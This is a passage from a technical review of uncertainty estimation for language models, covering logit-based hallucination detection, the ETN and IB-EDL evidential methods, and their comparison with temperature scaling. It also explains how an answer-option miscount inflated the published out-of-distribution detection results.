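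Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, compared raw logits with entropy and probability. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with hallucinated stretches labeled, and reproduced the logits for every token. The responses came from Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, with between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated stretches per model. For each position in a stretch, they calculated how well each score separated hallucinated tokens from normal ones. The scores included entropy, perplexity, the probability of the chosen token, its raw logit and the mean of all the logits.

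Detection depended heavily on a token's position within a hallucinated stretch. On the first token, entropy and perplexity had AUROCs close to 0.8 for all four models. On later tokens, every score's AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. Entropy gave the clearest signal, but no score worked well at every position. The median stretch was six to eight tokens long, so most hallucinated tokens were in the later positions, where detection nearly failed. Results also varied widely between individual responses, even for the first token.

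The later tokens are a good test of the claim that logits measure knowledge. Once a model has written the first part of an invented name, the rest can be easy to predict, so a high probability is normal. Ma and colleagues expect such tokens to have low AU and high EU, like the repeated drug name in their diabetes example. If low logits indicated missing knowledge even when the next token was obvious, raw logits should have had an advantage here. Snel and Oh found no such advantage, although they reversed any score whose average AUROC was below 0.5, which favours weak scores.

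This is evidence against the strong claim, but it doesn't refute LogTokU. The experiment tested neither the average of the K largest logits nor the product AU × EU. RAGTruth consists of tasks that provide the model with source material, such as summarization. A model can misreport an article even when it has general knowledge of the subject, so questions answered from memory might give a different result.

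### Learning the map from logits to evidence

Another response to the objection is to train a converter instead of assuming that logits are already evidence. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, do this with a small network, ETN, attached to a finished model. They first prove that cross-entropy does not determine the total strength. Their proof compares two cases. With four options, for example, the correct logit could be 0 and the others −10, or the correct logit could be 10 and the others 0. The loss is the same tiny number in both cases, but with the conversion that ETN uses (and 1 added to each concentration), the total strength is 4.7 in the first case and 16.1 in the second. The uncertainty masses are 0.85 and 0.25.

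ETN leaves the original model's weights alone. For a multiple-choice question, it works as follows:

1. The language model computes a logit for each option, as well as the last hidden state, the list of features from which it calculates those logits.
2. Two small networks, each with three layers, read the hidden state and output the shape and rate of a Gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers.
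3. ETN draws 20 multipliers a from that distribution.
4. For each multiplier, it sets the concentrations to αₖ = softplus(a × zₖ) + b. The softplus function, log(1 + exp(x)), is always positive and nearly equal to x when x is large. The constant b is learned and is the same for every option.
5. It averages the expected probabilities from the 20 Dirichlet distributions.

The multiplier is positive and b is shared, so the order of the options and the model's answer never change. The 20 draws take little compute because the language model runs only once.

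ETN learns to match a target Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 10,000 for the correct option and 1 for each of the others. A second term in the loss keeps the Gamma distribution close to a prior, which for language models peaks at 100 and has a variance of 5. The target is the same for common and obscure questions, so ETN doesn't learn from any direct record of how often a subject appeared in the language model's training data.

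A multiplier cannot remove an unwanted constant from the logits. For example, four options with logits of (20, 18, 17, 16) have a top softmax probability of 0.83. With a = 100 and b = 1, ETN gives the top option only 0.28, because softplus barely changes the ratios between large positive numbers. Subtracting 19 from every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but raises ETN's top probability to 0.97. ETN can adapt its multipliers to a particular model's logit level, but its output still depends on that level. Replacing the multiplier with a matrix could solve this in principle, since a matrix can subtract the average logit. However, Chun and colleagues found that using a matrix, or a separate multiplier for each option, often reduced accuracy.

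For the language-model experiments, they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with cross-entropy on two multiple-choice datasets, RACE (reading comprehension) and OBQA (elementary science). They then trained ETN on the validation questions and evaluated it on the test questions. For unfamiliar questions, they used parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, including mathematics and computer science.

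ETN kept Llama's accuracy at 89.7% on RACE and 88.8% on OBQA, while fine-tuning the model itself with an evidential loss on the same validation data gave 84.9% and 80.3%. ETN also had the best area under the precision–recall curve, the paper's main measure of uncertainty, in nearly every comparison. That measure is hard to interpret here because about 90% of the answers on RACE were correct, so even a random score would get about 0.90. The table therefore gives AUROCs from the supplement. The baseline is the top probability of a model fine-tuned further with cross-entropy. The evidence score is ETN's uncertainty mass for detecting errors and its mutual information (the epistemic part of the entropy split) for detecting unfamiliar questions.

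| Task | Model | Baseline top probability | ETN top probability | ETN evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on RACE | Llama | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Errors on OBQA | Llama | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Errors on RACE | Gemma | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Errors on OBQA | Gemma | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| RACE against MMLU | Llama | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| OBQA against MMLU | Llama | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
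| RACE against MMLU | Gemma | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| OBQA against MMLU | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

ETN's top probability beats the baseline in seven of the eight rows, mostly by a small margin. For OBQA against MMLU, the baseline and several other methods have identical results for the two models to two decimal places of a percentage, so one set may be a copying error. The evidence score is worse than ETN's top probability in every row. The gap is largest for errors on OBQA with Gemma, where the evidence score reaches 0.65 and the top probability 0.83. ETN seems to help mainly by producing better probabilities, and the amount of evidence is a less useful signal.

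It is also unclear which part of ETN produces the improvement. Chun and colleagues argue that the multiplier must vary from question to question. They compared ETN with static scaling, which uses one multiplier for all questions, and with AdaTS, an earlier method that predicts a separate one for each. On OBQA, static scaling was about 14% behind ETN on mutual information, but AdaTS was about 25% behind, so varying the multiplier can't be sufficient. Static scaling and AdaTS also used a different form of the evidential loss from ETN, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier.

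The ETN paper describes the method's benefits as largely empirical. It reports that scalar scaling, which uses one multiplier per question rather than one per option or a matrix, is often enough to turn logits into usable concentrations, and suggests that this may reflect limitations in evidential training itself. If one number per question is enough to imitate an evidential model, the evidential loss may mostly be setting the size of the concentrations.

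## How is a language model fine-tuned to output evidence?

ETN trains a small converter and leaves the language model unchanged. A more direct method is to fine-tune the model itself with a loss that treats its outputs as evidence. Fine-tuning is a natural place to intervene because it tends to damage calibration. According to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated but tend to become overconfident when developers adapt them to a particular domain.

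### From option letters to evidence

Most of this work uses multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model has to say which of four objects conducts electricity best: (A) a copper coin, (B) a pencil lead, (C) a wooden spoon or (D) a rubber glove. In the setup of Li and colleagues, it produces evidence as follows:

1. The model reads the question with its options and computes a logit for every token that could come next.
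2. The software keeps only the logits for the tokens A, B, C and D, which Li and colleagues call the pre-evidence. Suppose these are 6, 1.85, −6 and −6.
3. SoftPlus turns them into non-negative evidence, here 6, 2, 0 and 0 after rounding.
4. Adding 1 to each gives concentrations of 7, 3, 1 and 1, so the total strength S is 12.
5. Dividing by S gives expected probabilities of 0.58, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.08. The model answers A, with an uncertainty mass of 4/12, or 0.33.

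A softmax over the same four logits would give A a probability of 0.98. An evidential model needs much larger outputs to be equally confident, so fine-tuning has to teach it how large its outputs should be. Even with no evidence for the wrong options, the model needs evidence of 26 for the right one to reach 90% confidence, and 296 to reach 99%.

Updating all of a model's weights takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product BA of two much smaller matrices to it, and training changes only A and B (*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, 2025). If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, A and B have only 65,536 weights in total. Li and colleagues used rank 8 and adapted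 two of the matrices in each attention layer as well as the output layer.

### The loss on one question

The standard evidential loss, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced for images, has three terms:

L = Σₖ (yₖ − αₖ/S)² + Σₖ αₖ(S − αₖ) / (S²(S + 1)) + λ KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The first term is the squared error of the expected probabilities, so minimizing it moves them towards the correct answer. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as total strength grows. (Li and colleagues print αₖ + 1 instead of S + 1, apparently by mistake.) The two terms add up to the average squared error over the sets of probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution describes.

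The third term penalizes evidence for wrong options. Setting the correct option's concentration to 1 and leaving the others unchanged gives α̃. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the distribution with concentrations α̃ is from the one with no evidence. The weight λ scales the penalty.

The table gives the loss for the electricity question with λ = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration.

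| Concentrations | Correct option | Squared error | Variance | KL penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3, 1, 1) | A | 0.250 | 0.045 | 0.736 | 0.368 |
| (7, 3, 1, 1) | B | 0.917 | 0.045 | 2.157 | 1.177 |
| (7, 1, 1, 1) | A | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.164 |

In the first row the model's answer is correct, but the two units of evidence it assigned to the pencil lead increase the loss. Removing them, as in the last row, more than halves the loss. If the answer key listed B, the six units for the copper coin would count as evidence for a wrong option, and the loss would be about three times as high as in the first row.

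*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) varied the strength of the KL penalty for an image classifier with 100 categories. Without the penalty, the classifier was highly confident about every test image.

### Why the options have to be fixed

The formulas for total strength and uncertainty mass require a known number of options, K. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions rather than free text for this reason. But an option label such as "B" stands for a different answer in each question, unlike an image class such as "cat", which means the same thing for every photograph.

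In principle, the whole vocabulary could serve as the set of options. Li and colleagues develop their theory for a single token and note that a longer answer can be treated as a series of single-token targets. But using the whole vocabulary makes the "+ 1" a problem, because every token adds 1 to the total strength. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the right token would need evidence of about 288,000 to reach 90% confidence, compared with 26 for a question with four options.

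The loss also treats every option except one as wrong. This is reasonable for an exam question, but if the model is asked to name a president, the KL penalty would suppress evidence for other good answers. Even if training succeeded, the evidence would concern individual tokens, so two wordings of the same answer would compete with each other. A model that has learned to give evidence for option letters can still explain its choice, but its evidence doesn't apply to the explanation.

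### Why plain EDL can still be overconfident

The KL penalty leaves out the correct option, so it doesn't limit the evidence for that option. On a small training set, a large model can learn to answer almost every question correctly, and it can then keep lowering the loss by increasing the evidence for the correct answers. Increasing that evidence from 26 to 296, for example, reduces the first two terms from 0.019 to 0.0002 and raises the model's confidence to 99%. If the model is equally confident on new questions but gets only 80% of them right, it is badly overconfident.

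Researchers have proposed several remedies. R-EDL replaces the 1 in α = e + 1 with an adjustable constant, so that a given confidence no longer requires a fixed amount of evidence. I-EDL incorporates Fisher information, a measure of how much information data provide about a parameter, into the assumed distribution of the labels. VID, which comes from variational Bayesian inference, trains the predicted Dirichlet distribution to match a target distribution that depends on the correct answer.

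### How IB-EDL limits the evidence

Li and colleagues' method, IB-EDL, limits how much information about the question can reach the evidence. It uses an information bottleneck, a training objective that rewards an internal variable for predicting the answer and penalizes it for retaining other details of the input. The penalty is meant to discourage the model from retaining weak clues, such as a tendency for the longest option to be correct in its training set.

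Li and colleagues apply the bottleneck to the pre-evidence. Earlier work usually applied it to a middle layer and let the later layers learn an approximation of the mapping from that layer to the answer. Li and colleagues show that this approximation can invalidate the mathematical bound behind the loss. In an evidential model, fixed formulas convert the pre-evidence into the answer's probabilities, so no approximation is necessary.

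The model now outputs a normal distribution for each option instead of a single logit:

1. Two output layers read the same features. One gives a mean μₖ for each option and the other a spread σₖ.
2. The software draws 20 sets of pre-evidence from these distributions.
3. In training, it converts each set to concentrations, calculates the two squared-error terms and averages the results. It then adds the bottleneck penalty, multiplied by a weight β.
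4. When answering a question, it averages the 20 sets first and converts the average to concentrations once.

Apart from a constant, the penalty is

½ Σₖ (μₖ² + σₖ² − 2 ln σₖ)

which is lowest when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. If all questions produced that same distribution, the pre-evidence would carry no information about the question. The μₖ² part also makes large evidence costly. With β = 0.00001, the setting for Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, raising the correct option's mean from 26 to 296 adds about 0.43 to the loss, far more than the 0.019 it saves in squared error.

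The two forces balance at a definite point, which the table shows for a question the model has learned perfectly, ignoring the noise and assuming no evidence for the wrong options. The table uses the weights and accuracies of Llama3-8B.

| Dataset | β | Evidence at the balance point | Confidence at that point | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.00009 | 22 | 88% | 81% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.00001 | 40 | 93% | 89% |
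| SciQ | 0.0000005 | 89 | 97% | 94% |

So β partly limits how confident the model can be, and the best limit depends on how accurate the model is. Li and colleagues chose β by grid search for each combination of model and dataset, and their values for ordinary training data differ by a factor of up to 2,000. They recommend a larger β when ordinary fine-tuning gives low accuracy and a high ECE.

IB-EDL adds little computation. For Llama2-7B with its full vocabulary, the second output layer increases the number of parameters by 1.95%, and the whole method increases computation by 1.98%. On one H100 graphics processor, Llama3-8B answered 68 questions per second with IB-EDL and 70 after ordinary fine-tuning, while an ensemble of three models answered 26.

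### Calibration on six datasets

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on six multiple-choice datasets and ran each experiment three times. ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and SciQ contain science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. The other two, RACE and OpenBookQA (OBQA), also appear in the ETN experiments. They compared their method with several others, including Laplace-LoRA, from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). After standard fine-tuning, Laplace-LoRA estimates how uncertain the LoRA weights are, using a normal distribution around their final values.

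The table gives the ECE for Llama3-8B in percentage points.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.68 | 7.18 | 10.52 | 17.29 | 5.74 | 7.95 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 18.49 | 3.33 | 5.26 | 6.62 | 2.47 | 3.61 |
| EDL | 6.52 | 5.94 | 8.28 | 7.43 | 11.13 | 6.51 |
| VID | 10.96 | 3.33 | 5.99 | 8.38 | 2.60 | 4.58 |
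| I-EDL | 5.08 | 9.69 | 7.57 | 8.95 | 13.07 | 14.52 |
| R-EDL | 10.09 | 2.93 | 4.68 | 6.59 | 3.18 | 2.61 |
| IB-EDL | 2.78 | 2.70 | 2.34 | 4.34 | 3.86 | 4.47 |

IB-EDL had the lowest ECE on four of the six datasets, and its accuracy was close to or slightly above that of ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement on ARC-Challenge was large, from 19.68 points to 2.78, but IB-EDL's lead over R-EDL on ARC-Easy is well within the variation between runs. Laplace-LoRA and R-EDL had lower ECE than IB-EDL on both SciQ and RACE, and VID also had lower ECE on SciQ.

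With Llama2-7B, IB-EDL had the lowest ECE on all six datasets. With Mistral-7B, it had the lowest on three, and its ECE of 4.99 on SciQ was no better than the 4.98 of ordinary fine-tuning. Across the three models, it had the lowest ECE in 13 of 18 comparisons. Its lead also depends somewhat on how many confidence groups are used to calculate ECE. On OpenBookQA with Llama3-8B, its ECE was 2.34, against 4.68 for R-EDL, with the usual 15 groups, but 4.54 against 5.47 with 35.

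Plain EDL's ECE on SciQ was 11.13 points, nearly twice that of ordinary fine-tuning, and at least four of those points must come from underconfidence, which does not fit the usual explanation. Its accuracy was 93.1%, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 6.9 points. I-EDL's result on the same dataset leads to the same conclusion.

IB-EDL's loss adds the bottleneck but also drops the KL penalty on wrong options. That penalty could itself be making plain EDL too cautious. Li and colleagues tested different values of β and different numbers of samples, and every β they tried reduced the ECE of Llama2-7B on ARC-Challenge by at least 40% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. They did not report a version with neither the bottleneck nor the KL penalty, so the share of the gain that comes from the bottleneck is unknown.

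They also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA and tested its calibration on other datasets. On CommonsenseQA, the ECE was 4.51 points for IB-EDL and 27.85 for ordinary fine-tuning. But this experiment used an optional correction that adjusts each concentration in proportion to its σ, with a different value for each test set (−1 for ARC-Challenge, 3 for ARC-Easy and −5 for CommonsenseQA). A user with unfamiliar questions would not know which value to choose. Even with the correction, IB-EDL was less well calibrated than Laplace-LoRA and VID on ARC-Easy.

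### Training with 30% wrong labels

In another experiment, Li and colleagues randomly changed the answers to 30% of the training questions and tested the models on clean questions. With Llama3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 57.7% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 68.5% for IB-EDL. On OpenBookQA, ordinary fine-tuning reached 78.8% and IB-EDL reached 86.1%.

Most of this benefit came from evidential training in general. Plain EDL reached 69.4% on ARC-Challenge and 85.6% on OpenBookQA. The squared error may be part of the reason. It can't exceed 2 on any question, while cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels can dominate training. The bottleneck made more difference with Llama2-7B, where IB-EDL was about four points more accurate than plain EDL on ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA. R-EDL beat IB-EDL by ten points with Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge.

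Calibration was a different matter. The table shows the ECE of Llama3-8B after training on the noisy labels.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.26 | 8.52 | 3.72 | 8.43 | 16.29 | 19.61 |
| EDL | 11.01 | 24.29 | 41.29 | 34.19 | 48.36 | 34.92 |
| IB-EDL | 6.73 | 19.49 | 17.38 | 11.73 | 25.00 | 23.43 |

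IB-EDL was much better calibrated than plain EDL, but less well calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning on five of the six datasets. Li and colleagues compare calibration only among the evidential methods because, they argue, the others lose too much accuracy. That is fair for ARC-Challenge, but on RACE ordinary fine-tuning was almost exactly as accurate as IB-EDL (86.9% and 87.0%).

The evidential models were mostly underconfident here. If 30% of the training labels are wrong, a model that matches its training data will be about 70% confident. On SciQ, IB-EDL answered 93.5% of the clean test questions correctly, so we would expect a gap of about 23 points between its accuracy and its confidence, and its ECE was 25. Plain EDL's ECE was much higher, at 48. The KL penalty is a likely cause, because when a label is wrong, it penalizes evidence for the correct answer.

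### A comparison with temperature scaling

Li and colleagues did not compare IB-EDL with temperature scaling, one of the simplest ways to calibrate a classifier. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, chosen on a held-out set of questions. It doesn't change the model's answers and takes almost no computation.

*Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on the same six datasets, using Qwen2-7B and five runs per method. It also tests BLoB, which learns a distribution over the LoRA weights during fine-tuning and averages ten samples from it. The paper's own method, Duo, adds a smaller "sidekick" model, Qwen2-1.5B. Duo fine-tunes the two models separately, multiplies each model's logits by its own weight and adds the results. The two weights are the same for every question and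 are chosen using a held-out set. The table gives the ECE.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.05 | 4.74 | 9.55 | 14.38 | 4.75 | 5.63 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.35 | 1.53 | 4.13 | 3.54 | 3.07 | 2.73 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 9.79 | 3.55 | 7.03 | 10.95 | 3.81 | 4.77 |
| IB-EDL | 4.88 | 3.90 | 9.37 | 5.61 | 2.89 | 3.84 |
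| BLoB | 12.27 | 5.48 | 2.71 | 2.04 | 1.55 | 2.17 |
| Duo | 3.90 | 1.30 | 3.09 | 2.81 | 1.94 | 2.78 |
| Duo of two IB-EDL models | 2.73 | 1.07 | 2.81 | 3.65 | 2.19 | 2.10 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number after training, gave better calibration than IB-EDL on five of the six datasets, and on SciQ the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. IB-EDL gave better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning on all six datasets, although the gain on OpenBookQA was negligible.

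Evidential fine-tuning and temperature scaling seem to have much the same effect. When Akturk and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the IB-EDL model, its negative log-likelihood, another measure of how good its probabilities are, changed by at most 0.014. They conclude that the evidential loss had already set the temperature. Adding a sidekick, a smaller second model, helped more. A Duo of two IB-EDL models had a lower ECE than IB-EDL alone on every dataset. A Duo needs about 1.22 times the computation of its larger model.

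On CommonsenseQA, in the one run that Akturk and colleagues analyzed in detail, the ordinary model's wrong answers had an average confidence of 98%. Duo reduced this to 66%, mainly by shrinking the gaps between logits, and changed only about 2% of the answers.

IB-EDL might have done better with more tuning. Akturk and colleagues tried four or five values of β per dataset and picked the one with the lowest ECE on held-out questions. On ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, the smallest value they tried was best, so an even smaller one might have been better. On OpenBookQA they chose 0.00009, nine times the value that Li and colleagues used for Llama3-8B. By the earlier calculation, that value would limit confidence to about 88%, below the model's accuracy of 91%. They report that the best β does not transfer between models or datasets. This is a practical disadvantage compared with temperature scaling,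 whose single parameter is quick to find.

Yawei Li and David Rügamer, who helped develop IB-EDL, also co-wrote the study, so it is not independent. McNamara reran IB-EDL and plain EDL, using both the published code and a separate implementation, to examine how well they detect unfamiliar questions. For calibration, McNamara instead relies on the lower ECE that Li and colleagues published, taking it as a sign that IB-EDL works better in practice.

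### Newer models and generated text

Researchers have applied evidential fine-tuning to a few newer models, but these are still small. McNamara repeated the experiments with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and Chun and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in the ETN experiments. All of them used multiple-choice questions.

Li and colleagues leave generated text to future work, partly because researchers have not agreed on how to measure uncertainty in it. A rival method, *Bayesian-LoRA*, already covers text generation as well as mathematics and commonsense questions, and its largest model has 30 billion parameters. Evidential methods are not yet routine baselines. None of the six uncertainty-aware baselines in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), which include Laplace-LoRA and BLoB, is evidential.

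## Does low evidence reveal unfamiliar questions?

If a fine-tuned model's evidence behaves like a count of relevant observations, the model should have little evidence for questions unlike its training data and should assign them more uncertainty mass than familiar questions. Li and colleagues' IB-EDL paper includes the main test of this for language models, and its published results were excellent. In May 2026, McNamara traced much of that success to a mistake in how the code counted answer options.

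### The OpenBookQA test

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on OpenBookQA, a dataset of elementary science questions with four options each. They used AUROC to measure how well uncertainty mass separated OpenBookQA test questions from those of another dataset. They also tried the top expected probability as a score, treating a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. Ordinary fine-tuning produces no uncertainty mass, so only the second score is available for it.

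The main comparisons used ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA. For a larger shift, they added mathematics questions from MMLU, covering high-school mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. The table gives the published AUROCs for Llama3-8B. (For the MMLU test, the paper's text names Llama2-7B instead.)

| Method | Score | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | MMLU mathematics |
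|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | top probability | 0.631 | 0.581 | 0.644 | 0.914 |
| EDL | uncertainty mass | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.776 | 0.929 |
| IB-EDL | top probability | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.892 | 0.936 |
| IB-EDL | uncertainty mass | 0.926 | 0.948 | 0.855 | 0.936 |

The ARC-Easy result is odd because the IB-EDL model was trained on elementary science, yet its uncertainty mass is slightly higher on these easy science questions than on abstract algebra. The model also answered 87.9% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, almost the same as its 89.0% on OpenBookQA, so they don't seem to have been too hard for it.

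### Four options counted as five

When McNamara reran the experiment with the released code, she got AUROCs in the same high range, but her separate implementation, with the same prompts and training settings, gave much lower ones. While looking for the cause, she found that the released code gave every ARC question five answer options, A to E, although 7,750 of the 7,787 questions have four. The code correctly used four for OpenBookQA, so the two groups had different values of K.

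Uncertainty mass is K/S, so a larger K raises it unless the total strength S grows in proportion. Suppose a model has evidence of 26 for one option of an ARC question and none for the other three. Its total strength is 30 and its uncertainty mass is 4/30, or 0.133. If K becomes 5 while S stays at 30, the uncertainty mass rises to 5/30, or 0.167, even though the model and the question are the same.

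An OpenBookQA question with a total strength of 28 has an uncertainty mass of 4/28, or 0.143. The ARC question has a lower uncertainty mass than this when the options are counted correctly, which lowers the AUROC, but the wrong count makes its uncertainty mass higher, so the pair counts as a success. The same reversal happens in every pair where the familiar question's uncertainty mass is higher than the ARC question's correct value by less than 25%. Two groups of questions with the same evidence could therefore get a high AUROC, as long as the evidence varied little within each group.

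This may be why the error inflates IB-EDL's result so much. Its penalty on large evidence tends to keep the evidence for confident answers near a common level, about 40 for OpenBookQA. The uncertainty mass at that level is 4/44, or 0.091, and counting a fifth option raises it to 0.114. If most questions in both datasets are close to that level, nearly every ARC question gets a higher uncertainty mass than nearly every OpenBookQA question.

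Multiplying by 5/4 is exact only for McNamara's implementation, where she deliberately changed K but not S. The released code also includes the model's evidence for the token "E" in S. With no evidence for E, the total strength in the example would be 31 and the uncertainty mass 0.161. The uncertainty mass would stay at 0.133 only if E had a concentration of 7.5, the average of the other four. An unused letter would normally have less, so the uncertainty mass rises. The extra option also lowers the top expected probability from 27/30 to 27/31, which inflates the AUROC for that score too.

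Image classifiers are less prone to this mistake. A network trained on CIFAR-10 still has ten outputs when it is given images from CIFAR-100. In multiple-choice tests, however, the number of options, K, can change from one dataset to the next.

### Why the same number of extra options does no harm

McNamara proves that the problem is the difference in K between the groups, not its size. Suppose the software adds m empty options to every question, familiar or not. Each one adds 1 to K and, because of the "+ 1" in the concentrations, 1 to S. A question with uncertainty mass u then has

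u′ = (K + m) / (S + m) = u(K + m) / (K + mu)

The new value rises whenever u rises, so the questions stay in the same order. For example, questions with total strengths of 30 and 10 have uncertainty masses of 0.133 and 0.400. Adding an empty option changes these to 0.161 and 0.455. AUROC depends only on the order, so it doesn't change.

She checked this with plain EDL on ARC-Challenge, adding empty options either to the ARC questions alone or to both groups.

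| Options counted for OpenBookQA | Options counted for ARC-Challenge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.581 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.851 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.898 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.926 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.581 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.581 |

With enough imaginary options on one side, a score barely better than guessing looks like an excellent detector.

The proof covers only empty options. A real fifth option can receive evidence of its own, so using the same K for datasets with different numbers of real options doesn't make them comparable. Dividing entropy by its maximum, log K, doesn't fix the released code's results either. For IB-EDL on ARC-Easy, this normalized entropy had an AUROC of 0.906 with the wrong option count and 0.595 with the right one.

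### The corrected figures

When both groups have four options, IB-EDL's AUROC on ARC-Easy falls from 0.961 to 0.596 in the authors' code, and plain EDL's falls from 0.855 to 0.546. In the separate implementation, IB-EDL's AUROC falls from 0.972 to 0.545. The table gives McNamara's results for uncertainty mass with Llama3-8B.

| Method | Unfamiliar questions | Authors' code, five options | Authors' code, four | Separate code, five options | Separate code, four |
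|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | ARC-Challenge | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.859 | 0.581 |
| EDL | ARC-Easy | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.840 | 0.494 |
| EDL | CommonsenseQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.845 | 0.593 |
| EDL | MMLU mathematics | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.898 |
| IB-EDL | ARC-Challenge | 0.967 | 0.670 | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| IB-EDL | ARC-Easy | 0.961 | 0.596 | 0.972 | 0.545 |
| IB-EDL | CommonsenseQA | 0.941 | 0.597 | 0.962 | 0.687 |
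| IB-EDL | MMLU mathematics | 0.979 | 0.865 | 0.939 | 0.723 |

The ARC rows are the cleanest comparison because the same questions were scored twice. CommonsenseQA actually has five options, and reducing it to four meant dropping the questions whose correct answer was E, so the set of questions changed along with the number of options. The released code already used four options for MMLU, so the five-option figures in the MMLU rows only show what effect the error would have had.

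Counting five answer options instead of four also hid the difference between mild and severe shifts. In the separate implementation, IB-EDL scored 0.972 on ARC-Easy and 0.939 on mathematics with five options, so the science questions seemed more unfamiliar. With four options, the order reverses, and it scores 0.545 on ARC-Easy and 0.723 on mathematics.

### Near and far shifts

An AUROC close to 0.5 on ARC may mean that uncertainty mass is a poor detector, or that there was little shift to detect, since ARC and OpenBookQA both consist of multiple-choice science questions. McNamara suggests treating ARC as a near shift and the mathematics questions as a far one. She also distinguishes a change of subject from a change of format. A model that has only chosen among four options might be uncertain when given five, whatever the subject.

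The similarity between the datasets could reasonably explain the weak detection on ARC-Easy. It is a less convincing explanation for CommonsenseQA, where Li and colleagues' IB-EDL model was right only 71.3% of the time, almost 18 percentage points below its accuracy on OpenBookQA. CommonsenseQA has an extra option, but that alone would not explain such a large drop. A user would want a warning about questions like these, yet the matched AUROCs for IB-EDL are only 0.597 and 0.687.

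The mathematics results are better, but the questions are difficult as well as unfamiliar, so a score that tracked only difficulty would also separate them from elementary science. McNamara's repeat of the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B-Base gives some reason to suspect that evidence tracks difficulty. With four options, the AUROC on ARC-Easy was 0.406 for IB-EDL and 0.376 for plain EDL. Both are below 0.5, so the model usually had more evidence for ARC-Easy questions than for questions from the dataset on which it was fine-tuned. This is easier to explain if evidence measures how easy a question is than if it measures closeness to the fine-tuning data, although the model may also have learned the ARC material before fine-tuning. A more informative test would include easy questions on a new subject and hard questions on a familiar one.

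### Uncertainty mass against top probability

Even on mathematics, it isn't clear that the amount of evidence helps. The table compares the two scores in McNamara's matched experiments on MMLU.

| Model and code | EDL top probability | EDL uncertainty mass | IB-EDL top probability | IB-EDL uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, authors' code | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.865 |
| Llama3-8B, separate code | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.870 | 0.723 |
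| Qwen3.5-9B-Base, separate code | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.925 | 0.717 |

For plain EDL, the two scores are almost interchangeable, possibly for a simple algebraic reason. When all the evidence supports one of four options, the other three concentrations are 1, so the top expected probability is 1 − 3/S and the uncertainty mass is 4/S. Both depend only on S, so they put the questions in the same order. Plain EDL's KL penalty pushes the model towards this situation by discouraging evidence for wrong options.

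IB-EDL has no such penalty, so its evidence may be more spread out. Evidence of (40, 0, 0, 0) and evidence of (10, 10, 10, 10) both give a total strength of 44 and an uncertainty mass of 0.091, but the top probability is 0.93 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. If IB-EDL often divides its evidence on hard mathematics questions, top probability will flag them but uncertainty mass will not. This would account for the gap in the table, though neither paper reports how the evidence was divided.

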